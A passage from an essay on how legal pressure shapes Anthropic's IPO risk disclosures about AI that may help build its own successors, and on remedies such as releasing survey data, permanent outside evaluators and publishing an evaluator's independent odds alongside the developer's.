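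Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of in a company's risk factors, because a listed risk is harder to sue over. They would do so whether or not the founders were worried. This weakens the test of Anthropic's sincerity that the article in the Miami Herald proposed in June, which was to treat the warning as real if the language about slowing down survived legal review and appeared in the risk factors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says that a company must publish all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors. A better test will be to compare the draft of 1 June with the final version and see what the lawyers added, softened or removed.

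Legal pressure can also bring out facts that a voluntary report would omit. Anthropic later amended the filing. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company admits in the new version that it had used AI to help develop models and that its staff did not recognise jumps in those models' capabilities until development was complete. Anthropic may have added this because a federal appeals court has allowed investors to sue companies, including Alphabet and Facebook, for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. The magazine also reports that Anthropic says in the filing that it could soon reach a sharp acceleration in progress, although it has not judged that any existing model crosses that threshold. This information is at least as useful as the number of lines of code to a reader trying to choose between Anthropic's second and third scenarios.

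No court appears to have ruled yet on a developer's projection about dangerous AI. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the safe harbour can cover its later projections, and it has less excuse for leaving out dates and odds. OpenAI has delayed its initial public offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If OpenAI repeats its March 2028 target in its prospectus, the safe harbour will not cover it, and investors will be able to see whether the company met the target less than a year and a half later.

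Congress could extend the safe harbour to projections of danger in the prospectus for an initial public offering, provided the company stated its conditions, evidence and probabilities. The extension would need to exclude claims about revenue, or companies would present sales forecasts as safety warnings. Even then, the two would be hard to separate when a company plans to sell the same capability it warns about.

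### Remedies

Anthropic could answer many of the objections to *When AI builds itself* by releasing data, with little downside. It could publish all 130 answers to its staff survey instead of the median. It could also let outsiders judge a random sample of the 256 research moments, since a Claude model judged them all and might favour suggestions that resemble its own. Some of these moments would reveal trade secrets, but Anthropic could follow the sensible rule that SB 53 sets for its own documents. A developer may remove such material but must describe what kind it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

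Where data must stay secret, an outside evaluator can examine it. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was better than the company's own, because METR looked for other explanations and gave a range. But because of the redactions, readers had to trust METR instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the evaluator can choose its own questions, publish conclusions the company dislikes, and return without being invited. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. Zvi expects Anthropic to keep that promise even though it will not slow down alone.

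Keeping authors apart from communications staff would help less. Anthropic deserves credit for naming everyone who gave feedback on the report, including Sasha de Marigny, its head of communications. Someone in that job can make a report clearer, but readers can't tell whether she also made it more dramatic. But Clark, as a co-founder, has far more at stake in the company's success than a press officer, and he promoted the report himself. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, he said the company saw indications that AI progress would speed up, and the article opened with the claim that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement. That opening left out the condition attached to the projection, and separating the departments would not have prevented the omission.

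Banks have tried this remedy. Before 2003, their analysts often recommended the shares of companies that paid the same banks for other services. A settlement with regulators then separated research from investment banking at the largest firms. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts with such ties no longer issued more optimistic recommendations than others, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations also became less informative overall. Separating a developer's authors in this way might likewise make their projections more balanced but less useful, particularly if it cut them off from the people running the experiments.

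A developer could instead publish an outside evaluator's projection alongside its own. The evaluator would have access to the same data and would record its odds for each scenario before publication, and the developer would print those odds whatever they were. If Anthropic had done this in June, readers could have compared "plausible" with Clark's 60 per cent and with the estimate of an evaluator who owned no shares in the company.
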